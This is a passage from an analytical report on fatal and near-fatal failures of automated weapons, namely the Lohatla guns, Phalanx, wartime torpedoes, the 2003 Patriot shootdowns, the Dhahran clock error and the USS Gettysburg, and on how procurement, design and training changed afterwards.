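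Its two larger demands were a redesign to make the guns safer to handle and a new operational test, which the guns would have to pass before the army accepted them again. In effect, a weapon in service since 1991 had to go back through part of the process for buying a new one.

The suspension covered the guns but not the rest of air defence. Less than two weeks after the deaths, Engelbrecht (2007) reported in *A million rand a shot* that the same corps was about to fire its first anti-aircraft missile, the Starstreak, part of an R801 million contract from 2002. ITWeb valued the missiles, radar and fire-control equipment due over the following two years at R3 billion.

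The guns also returned to service. Sometime after the accident, the army ordered $446,898 worth of spares and accessories for them, according to Army Technology. The supplier was Intertechnic Contracting, apparently the firm that ITWeb had described in 2007 as Oerlikon's local agent. If so, the army was still buying from the original manufacturer's representative after its own inquiry had accused the manufacturer of withholding a warning. The order shows that the army meant to keep the guns running, but not whether the new parts differed from the ones that broke.

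By 2013 the army had a project to upgrade its Mk 5 guns to the newest standard, the Mk 7. Mining Weekly's *European major suggests local content for possible SA air defence upgrade* explains why. Other countries had acquired guns that could shoot down rockets and mortar bombs as well as aircraft. South Africa had none, although rebels might fire rockets or mortar bombs at its soldiers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The article gives no safety reason for the upgrade and does not mention Lohatla.

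In March 2014 the German company Rheinmetall, which had absorbed Oerlikon, announced that it had won the contract. It was to supply Skyshield fire-control units, which direct the guns, and to refit some of the guns for a new type of shell. A device at the muzzle sets each shell's timer as it leaves the barrel, and the shell then releases 152 tungsten pellets in the path of its target. The contract also covered logistics and training. Shephard Media's *Rheinmetall signs South African air defence contract* gave 2017 as the planned completion date. Rheinmetall did not disclose the price.

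The refit redesigned the guns, but there is no sign that it included the redesign the board had asked for. The published descriptions cover accuracy, ammunition and the range of targets, but do not mention the selector lever, the gearbox or end-stops. Engineers may have replaced the weak part during the refit, or the army may have replaced it years before. Neither the army nor the manufacturer seems to have announced the replacement or the new acceptance test.

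Engineering News wrote in 2014 that the army "currently operates" the guns, so they were still in service more than six years after the accident. Their present condition is unclear. The contract shows what the government ordered, but there is no public confirmation that Rheinmetall completed the work or that all 48 guns still fire.

### Phalanx

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship from missiles in the last seconds before they would hit. It was built to find, track and shoot at targets by itself, unlike the guns at Lohatla. It can open fire two seconds after detecting a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

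In October 1989 the American cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx during an exercise off Virginia. Projectiles or fragments struck another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring a second sailor. By the usual account, the gun had already hit its target, a drone, and fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. If that is right, the gun was working, but its software wrongly classified the falling wreck as a threat and did not account for the ship behind it.

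The other well-known accident killed nobody but is better documented. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack jet was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, west of Hawaii, to test how quickly the ship could respond. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet and then engage the target behind it, but the Phalanx shot down the jet. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's crew picked them up.

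The next day, American and Japanese officials halted live firing by the ships in the exercise. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault, saying the gun was supposed to be programmed so it could not hit the aircraft. By October the Japanese Defense Agency had concluded that human error was to blame, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, and the captain did not notice the mistake. Both were to face discipline.

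How bad that mistake was depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two governments disagreed about. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the American figure as about 2.5 miles and the Japanese one as 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been roughly 25 seconds behind it with the longer cable and about half a second behind with the shorter one. A 25-second gap would mean the officer who fired early skipped a step, while a half-second gap would mean the exercise left almost no room for error and its planners deserve a share of the blame. The finding also does not explain what happened to the programming meant to protect the jet. As with the Vincennes, investigators who blamed the crew had less reason to examine the equipment.

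After the Yugiri hit the jet, Phalanx's makers added infrared and video cameras that point where the gun points, so that a crew can look at a target before shooting. The War Zone notes that this helps to prevent fratricide, but it also describes the cameras as a way to engage targets on the surface of the sea. Navies had a reason to want them even without the accident, so the upgrade is weak evidence that the accident led to a redesign.

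The evidence on purchases is much stronger. Britain, South Korea and Taiwan all ordered the later version of Phalanx with the cameras, and Taiwan's order included upgrades for eight older guns. The United States also put Phalanx on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. Mining Weekly cites this land-based use to explain the rise of the kind of defence South Africa lacked.

### Torpedoes that circled back

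The torpedoes that American submarines carried in the Second World War were much less automated. A gyroscope kept the electric Mark 18 on a course the crew had set before firing. The torpedo could not search for a ship, and nobody could correct its course once it was fired.

On the night of 24 October 1944, the submarine USS Tang had two Mark 18 torpedoes left after attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait. The crew spent about an hour checking them. The U.S. Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, records that they pulled the torpedoes partly out of their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and saw that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first torpedo ran straight. The second turned sharply left as it left the tube and kept turning. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after launch.

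The torpedo's one relevant safeguard was an exploder that armed only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds of running. This protected the crew from an explosion just outside the tube, but not from a torpedo that took 20 seconds to come back. Only nine of the crew survived, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Tang (SS-306)*, and the Japanese held them prisoner until the end of the war.

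The Navy went on to use the Mark 18 more than ever. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Three*, from a history of American torpedoes, puts production at about 9,000. The Mark 18 made up 30 per cent of the torpedoes that American submarines fired in 1944 and 70 per cent in 1945. The Navy did not yet have the survivors' account of the loss of the Tang, so the increase does not necessarily show indifference to that loss. Tang's captain wrote his report from memory after his release, about a year after the sinking.

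The Navy knew about circling in general. In *H-008-3*, Cox (2017) lists it as the fourth major flaw of the Mark 14, the standard submarine torpedo at the start of the war, and writes that it "was never completely solved". The other three flaws were that the torpedo ran too deep, its magnetic exploder went off early and its contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. The Navy's ordnance bureau first blamed submarine captains for the misses, but tests in 1942 and 1943 proved the captains right. By early 1944 the Navy had corrected these three flaws.

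The Navy corrected three faults that let enemy ships escape, but the fault that endangered its own submarines persisted. The corrected faults also mattered more often, so this order of priorities may be less callous than it looks. By mid-1942 Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little success. Cox knows of no American submarine sunk by a circling Mark 14. A circular run sank USS Tullibee in March 1944, but the type of torpedo is unknown.

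According to a note in the post-war damage report on the Tang, the ordnance bureau was developing a device to prevent circular runs. It is unclear whether the Navy fitted it to existing torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Five* says the Navy had retired the Mark 18 by 1950. The Navy had reasons other than circular runs to retire it, since the torpedo was slow and short-ranged, and the post-war Navy had far fewer submarines, a much smaller budget and huge stocks of torpedoes. It kept the Mark 14, which also tended to circle, until March 1980.

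The wartime losses most clearly affected the design of a new weapon. In 1945 General Electric began work on the Mark 35, a torpedo that would find submarines by sound. NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, reports that the specification included an "anti-circular feature" to stop the torpedo from turning back on the ship that launched it, because this had occasionally happened during the war "with disastrous results". A homing torpedo needed this safeguard even more than the Mark 18 had, because it circled on purpose while searching and could home on the noise of its own ship.

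The Navy bought about 500 Mark 35 homing torpedoes, which saw little use. Between 1949 and 1954, it also bought about 3,000 Mark 27 Mod 4 homing torpedoes, which ran in a straight line away from the submarine for a preset distance before circling.

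## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns, unlike the Lohatla accident, involved a computer that identified targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, software labelled two allied aircraft as enemy missiles, and American Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three airmen.

The coalition had sent Patriot batteries to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were guarding, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused deaths or damage.

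### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, which their rules allowed.

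Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles mainly by how they flew. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many types in use worldwide. This made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

An IFF reply would still have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted code, but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,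 so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left the battery with only one means of identifying a friendly aircraft, which failed.

It is unclear how long the crew had. The RAF inquiry gave them about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. A newspaper report in the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about a minute's flying time from the battery, so the longer figure may be the time before the supposed missile arrived, and the shorter one the time left to decide whether to fire. With a minute, the crew could perhaps have asked neighbouring units about the track. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified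 it as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The U.S. and British governments both announced their findings on 14 May 2004. U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause and listed Patriot's broad criteria and its rules of engagement alongside the transponder.

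These versions pointed to different repairs. A broken transponder was a reason to modify the Tornado, and Britain acted on it. The RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with ground controllers after each take-off, and the newspaper report mentions steps to fit a new IFF system to all Tornados. But Britain could not modify an American weapon, so on Patriot the inquiry could only recommend sending its report to the Americans and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did.

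### False missiles and an F-16

On 24 March a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt, perhaps because the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, as Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that July.

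By then some Patriot soldiers already distrusted their screens. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait since February. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes radars that repeatedly showed missiles where there were none and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, who did not have one.

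According to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders improvised a safeguard. They left Patriot in automatic mode but switched its launchers to standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each shot.

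Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile to their battalion's command centre. According to Riggs's sources, the computer predicted that the missile would land on one of those batteries. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the launchers brought to ready.

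Hawley writes that the tactical director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only being on standby kept them from firing. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired by itself. Two interceptors destroyed White's aircraft and killed him.

According to Hawley, there was no missile, and the batteries fired at a false track produced by interference between radars. They used a new type of interceptor, the PAC-3, which destroys a target by colliding with it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker found a nearby Hornet instead of a ballistic missile. Central Command gave a simpler explanation in December 2004, concluding that both batteries had misidentified the Hornet itself as a missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

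Riggs reports an incident that fits Central Command's version slightly better. White was flying with another Hornet, and a battery about 100 miles to the south saw that aircraft's symbol change from "unknown" to an enemy missile. The crew there had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire, although they had orders to launch. If two aircraft flying together both appeared as missiles on Patriot screens, the system probably misidentified the aircraft themselves rather than producing a random false track that happened to be near them. But nobody can settle the question, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Investigators therefore had no equivalent of the Aegis tapes, which had been used to check what the crew of the Vincennes believed.

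The crew that fired could in principle have made the same check. Riggs describes a button that brought up a track's speed, which would have shown whether it was moving like a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could press it. As on the Vincennes, the most useful measurement was available but did not appear on the main display.

Central Command found that soldiers had violated procedures when readying the launchers, but its published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight and believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had taught them.

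The standby rule, which commanders had added as a safeguard after an earlier fratricide, also contributed to this one. Under the rule, an ordinary order to "get ready" was in effect an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

### A setting designed for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once its crew gave permission, Safeguard ran the battle almost entirely by itself.

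That made sense for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear attack. There is no friendly traffic at that height, and missing a warhead would be far worse than firing at the wrong object. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, helicopters and returning bombers, where it is far more likely to misclassify an object and that object is much more likely to have people in it.

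Hawley also complains that automatic mode had few points at which an operator could influence a decision while the computer handled the rest. No setting combined the speed of automatic mode with a requirement for human consent, so commanders who wanted both resorted to the launchers' standby switch.

Hawley objected when the Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on what research had shown about people supervising automated systems, and tried to persuade the Army's system and training developers to be cautious, but "got nowhere". The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the head of the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

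This is Hawley's own account, and the Army Research Laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the accidents. He writes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make with such a system, but are very poor at predicting when or how often they will happen.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence school, asked the laboratory how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years before by designers, testers and commanders. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes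 misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem or covered it in training. Crews therefore believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

The team recommended redesigning the system so that soldiers made the final decision to fire, and raising the crews' expertise. The Army's own inquiry had concluded that soldiers with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon.

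### Two mistakes in two and a half million chances

A system does not have to make many mistakes to kill friendly aircrew. The Defense Science Board's figures show why. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had one chance to misidentify every flight, the number of chances was

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000.

At one fatal mistake per million chances, the expected number of shootdowns is 2.46. Two happened.

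The figure of 2.46 million encounters is an upper limit, because the Army had spread its batteries over eight countries and no unit could see every flight. If only a tenth of those encounters took place, there were 246,000, and two shootdowns would mean one mistake in 123,000 encounters, which most people would still call a low error rate.

Yet American Patriot units fired on only eleven targets in the war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The laboratory called this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. The two rates are compatible because the first divides the mistakes by all the friendly flights a battery might have shot at, while the second divides them by the number of times a battery fired.

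The rates are so far apart because real targets were rare. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With one mistake per million chances, Patriot would be expected to fire on 2.46 friendly aircraft as well as the nine real missiles, so 21 per cent of its engagements would be fratricides. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles while the same aircraft were flying, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent with the same software. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which an operator who trusted a missile symbol would nearly always be right. In Iraq the symbol was much more likely to be wrong, and the screen did not show operators this.

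The one-in-a-million rate applies only to mistakes that ended in a shootdown. Patriot misclassified objects far more often. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks, almost all of which crews ignored or recognised in time. The day after White's death, Riggs's old battery saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and was authorised to fire, but its officers did not because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. Crews were therefore already preventing most of the accidents the software might have caused, although the Army had trained them not to question it.

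The errors were much more likely when an aircraft with a dead transponder descended towards a battery, or when several radars operated close together. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such cases, so testers have to look for these conditions deliberately. If the chance of error on each track is one in a million, a test with 10,000 friendly tracks has about a 1 per cent chance of producing an error.

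The Board drew similar conclusions. It wanted to give operators more control, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and repair Mode 4. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

### What changed and what did not

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's firing in wartime, responded most quickly. After White's death it withdrew permission to fire, even in self-defence, unless one of its own controllers authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thought the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the order might have caused the opposite failure, like the one at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to engage a missile that then killed American soldiers. The Air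 Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

The Army also changed the weapon. Engineers replaced the improvised standby rule with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers stay ready but the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This directly fixed the fault that had killed White. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) also listed satellite radios for battalion headquarters and better software for classifying aircraft.

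The Army also changed how it made firing decisions so that more people would review them. It tested a larger command post at battalion level, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should handle an engagement alone. Instructors added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to the training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

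According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past fratricides, though the system still has the setting. This is a rare case in which an official source attributes a lasting restriction on an automated weapon directly to accidents. However, the restriction only changes how the Army uses Patriot, and a commander could reverse it without buying anything.

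Training and staffing changed much less. By Hawley's account in 2017, the Army had added new exercises to old courses without lengthening them much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. His team had designed a new way to teach crews through repeated practice with difficult cases, and a trial of it went well. Units could then buy the training equipment used in the trial, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

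In 2006 the Army tested PDB-6, a software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley wrote the following year that simulated fratricides were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached the required standard before the test began, and the Army's request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. Hawley has spent his career arguing for more attention to operators, but J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's own test director, agreed with him on the main point. After a later test, Gilmore wrote that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews in tests were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

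For about two decades, air-defence weapons had also been subject to a rule requiring "positive human control", similar to the one in the Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and Hawley thought that in practice "a warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

### The replacement that the United States did not buy

The Defense Science Board did not recommend buying fewer Patriots after the shootdowns. It expected them to remain the main American air and missile defence "well into the future" and wanted the Army to maintain and upgrade them. It looked to a successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), for a more complete solution. The United States was developing MEADS with Germany and Italy.

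MEADS was a reasonable place to make the fixes. Each battery would have three radars covering every direction and would exchange data with other air-defence systems, so its crew would be less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado. The Army planned to add MEADS parts and software to its Patriot units gradually until the whole force had converted, around 2015. The Board warned that the conversion would be difficult and advised keeping Patriot strong in the meantime.

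The conversion never happened. In February 2011 the Pentagon decided to pay its agreed share of MEADS's development and then stop. The next month a Pentagon official told Congress that the United States would "not pursue procurement and production of MEADS", as recorded in *Ballistic Missile Defense Program Progress* (Ahern, 2011).

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011) gives the reasons. Production was first due to start in 2007, then in 2014, and by late 2010 it was expected no earlier than 2018. Finishing development would cost the United States at least $974 million more than planned, and certifying and integrating the system would cost another $800 million. Because MEADS was so late, the Army would have to modernise Patriot anyway. The Pentagon could not afford both, and it was also worried about the MEADS programme's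 poor management record. Neither the fact sheet nor the testimony mentions the shootdowns.

The United States dropped MEADS, the programme that was supposed to prevent such accidents, partly to pay for Patriot, the weapon that had caused them. By then American taxpayers had spent about $1.5 billion on developing MEADS, with about $800 million still to come. That spending produced the MSE, an improved PAC-3 missile that the Army is now buying for Patriot. The MSE was the baseline missile for MEADS, according to the Department of Defense's *Patriot/MEADS CAP December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013).

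### Patriot purchases after 2003

Patriot procurement did not pause after the shootdowns. On 25 March 2003, three days after the Tornado was lost, the Bush administration asked Congress for $3.7 billion to replace munitions used in the war, including Patriot missiles. The Arms Control Association reported that the Army had received just over 50 PAC-3s by the end of 2002, and that the Pentagon planned to have up to 348 by the end of 2005. These plans were made before the accidents, so they show only that officials had already planned to expand the programme. Later spending is better evidence, and GAO's *Patriot Modernization* (2016) puts the cost of the Army's planned upgrades between 2013 and 2021 at about $2.9 billion.

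GAO describes the upgrades mainly as a response to more advanced enemy missiles and jamming, and to ageing parts. Some also addressed the causes of the shootdowns, but slowly. In 2016 the Army still listed a limited ability to "accurately classify, identify, and discriminate aircraft, missiles, and objects" among its high-priority gaps. GAO also found that the Army had no way to track the upgrades against their original cost, schedule and performance targets, so outsiders cannot easily judge how late a particular repair was.

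Patriot got full use of Mode 5, the IFF code that replaced Mode 4, in an upgrade called PDB-8. The first battalions received it in 2017, and nine of the Army's fifteen had it by August 2019, according to Sheftick (2019), in *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization*. The Army expected to finish in 2021. Patriot crews waited at least 14 years after the Tornado was shot down for a better way of recognising friendly aircraft. Mode 5 alone would not have saved the Tornado, since a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode.

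PDB-8 also lets operators request more information about what a target is, which an Army warrant officer told Sheftick would "help prevent fratricide". The same upgrade removes false tracks that enemy jamming creates, but the ones in Iraq apparently came from Patriot's own radars, so it is uncertain whether this would have helped White.

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) was to provide the wider connections planned for MEADS. It links different kinds of radars and launchers and combines their data into one picture. If one radar shows a missile and another shows an aircraft, IBCS can compare the two before anyone fires, and GAO lists preventing fratricide among its intended benefits. The Army tested it with soldiers in 2016 and again in 2020, when DOT&E reported signs of better reliability. Inside Defense reported a plan to give it to the first Patriot battalions from mid-2025, which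 means a crew like the one in Kuwait would have waited at least 22 years for data from a second radar.

The Army has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans to add one a year from 2029 to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service estimates that equipping a battalion with IBCS and a new radar costs $1.792 billion, or about $5.4 billion for three. The Army says it is adding battalions because its Patriot units are its "most stressed force element", according to TWZ's *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*.

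Foreign governments have also kept buying Patriot. The Congressional Research Service lists 19 that have acquired it or to which Washington has proposed selling it, including Kuwait, where the Tornado was shot down. Denmark withdrew a request for Patriot in September 2025 and chose a French-Italian system, and Switzerland was reportedly considering a European alternative in March 2026. A reported reason in both cases was that Patriot would take too long to arrive.

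## Failures that were followed by more spending

Twelve years before Patriot fired at the wrong targets in the 2003 shootdowns, it failed to engage a real one. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. No other attack in the war killed more Americans. No Patriot fired at the Scud, and Army investigators blamed a computer failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

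A government that loses people because a weapon did not fire has a reason to spend more on that weapon. But such failures tend to happen in wars, when governments spend more on weapons anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the later spending was due to the failure.

### The clock at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains what went wrong. Engineers had designed Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to run for a few hours and then move. In Saudi Arabia, the Army generally kept its batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound.

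When Patriot's radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer calculates where the object should appear next and processes only the echoes from that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The computer cannot track the missile if the gate is in the wrong place.

To place the gate, the computer needs the target's velocity and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program converted the count into seconds. A binary computer cannot store one tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits and lost the rest. GAO's figures match a stored value of

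209,715 ÷ 2,097,152 = 0.0999999046,

which is about 0.0000000954 seconds too small. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds.

The journal Science called this a "minute mathematical error", as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, recounts. It amounts to about one part in a million, but a Scud travels hundreds of metres in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the gate would move:

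| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances are based on a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud at either speed, because Patriot loses its target once the gate has shifted by about 137 metres, which happens after about 20 hours.

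To predict where a target will be, a computer mainly needs the short interval between two radar detections. If both times come from the same inaccurate conversion, nearly all of the error cancels out. The drift could do this much harm only if the program somewhere combined a time that contained the error with one that did not, and GAO does not say where that happened.

### Two weeks' warning

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

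Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Since the shift grows steadily with time, Army officials could have calculated from the Israeli figure that a battery would fail after about 20 hours. They did not, because they assumed no other users ran their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

The Army released a software correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but didn't say how long that was. The battery at Dhahran must have started its final run at about that time, since it had been on for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of wartime transport.

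The crew could have avoided the failure without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the message of 21 February had told crews to do this every few hours, the battery would probably have been able to track the Scud.

The repair was complete, at least at Dhahran, a day after the soldiers died. The Army then ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems, and in September 1991 the project office promised to keep re-examining Patriot's algorithms. GAO did not give a cost for this work, but it must have been very small compared with the billions that the Army later planned to spend on upgrades.

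None of that later money was needed to correct the clock. A stronger reason to improve Patriot was its doubtful record against the Scuds it did fire at. The Army's project manager said it had succeeded against 70 per cent of them, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. If Patriot often missed, the Army needed a better interceptor even with the clock corrected. The deaths at Dhahran may have made it easier to ask for one, but that is a guess.

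According to Hawley, the Army also began relying on automatic mode after this war. Automatic mode would not have helped at Dhahran, because the battery was searching in the wrong place, not responding too slowly. Still, it is natural to want a faster response after a missile gets through.

### The Gettysburg

The link between accident and later spending is much clearer for the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes. In December 2024 the cruiser ran air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group first attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis responded within hours with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

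Early on 22 December, an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets was coming in to land on the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew mistook it for a Houthi cruise missile and fired an SM-2, one of the Navy's Standard Missiles. The two airmen saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Another Super Hornet, which they had just refuelled, was about a minute behind them. Its crew saw a second missile turn towards their jet. The pilot accelerated, with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

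Nobody died, mostly by luck. The first crew saw the missile in time, and the second missile's motor burned out before it could reach the other jet. The Navy faced the same decision about Aegis as it would have after four deaths. The case is also useful because the Navy has published how much it spent afterwards, which armed forces rarely do.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. It runs to 152 pages and describes an entirely avoidable accident, according to Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*. Much of the equipment that should have shown the crew where their own aircraft were was unreliable that night:

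- Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The ship's IFF equipment had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed out-of-date replies, or failed to display Mode 5 replies at all.
- The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
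- The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The IFF fault mattered most because it defeated a safeguard. Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before any missile launch and will not let the Gettysburg fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an analysis of the accident. But this safeguard works only if the ship can receive and process the reply. Otherwise, a friendly jet looks the same as an enemy missile, since neither appears to answer. The RAF Tornado was lost in 2003 after its own transponder failed, but in this case the fault was on the ship. The sailors on watch did not know about it, so they had no reason to treat the missing reply as a sign of broken equipment.

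The American Homefront Project (2025) reported soon after the accident that the ship had the latest version of Aegis.

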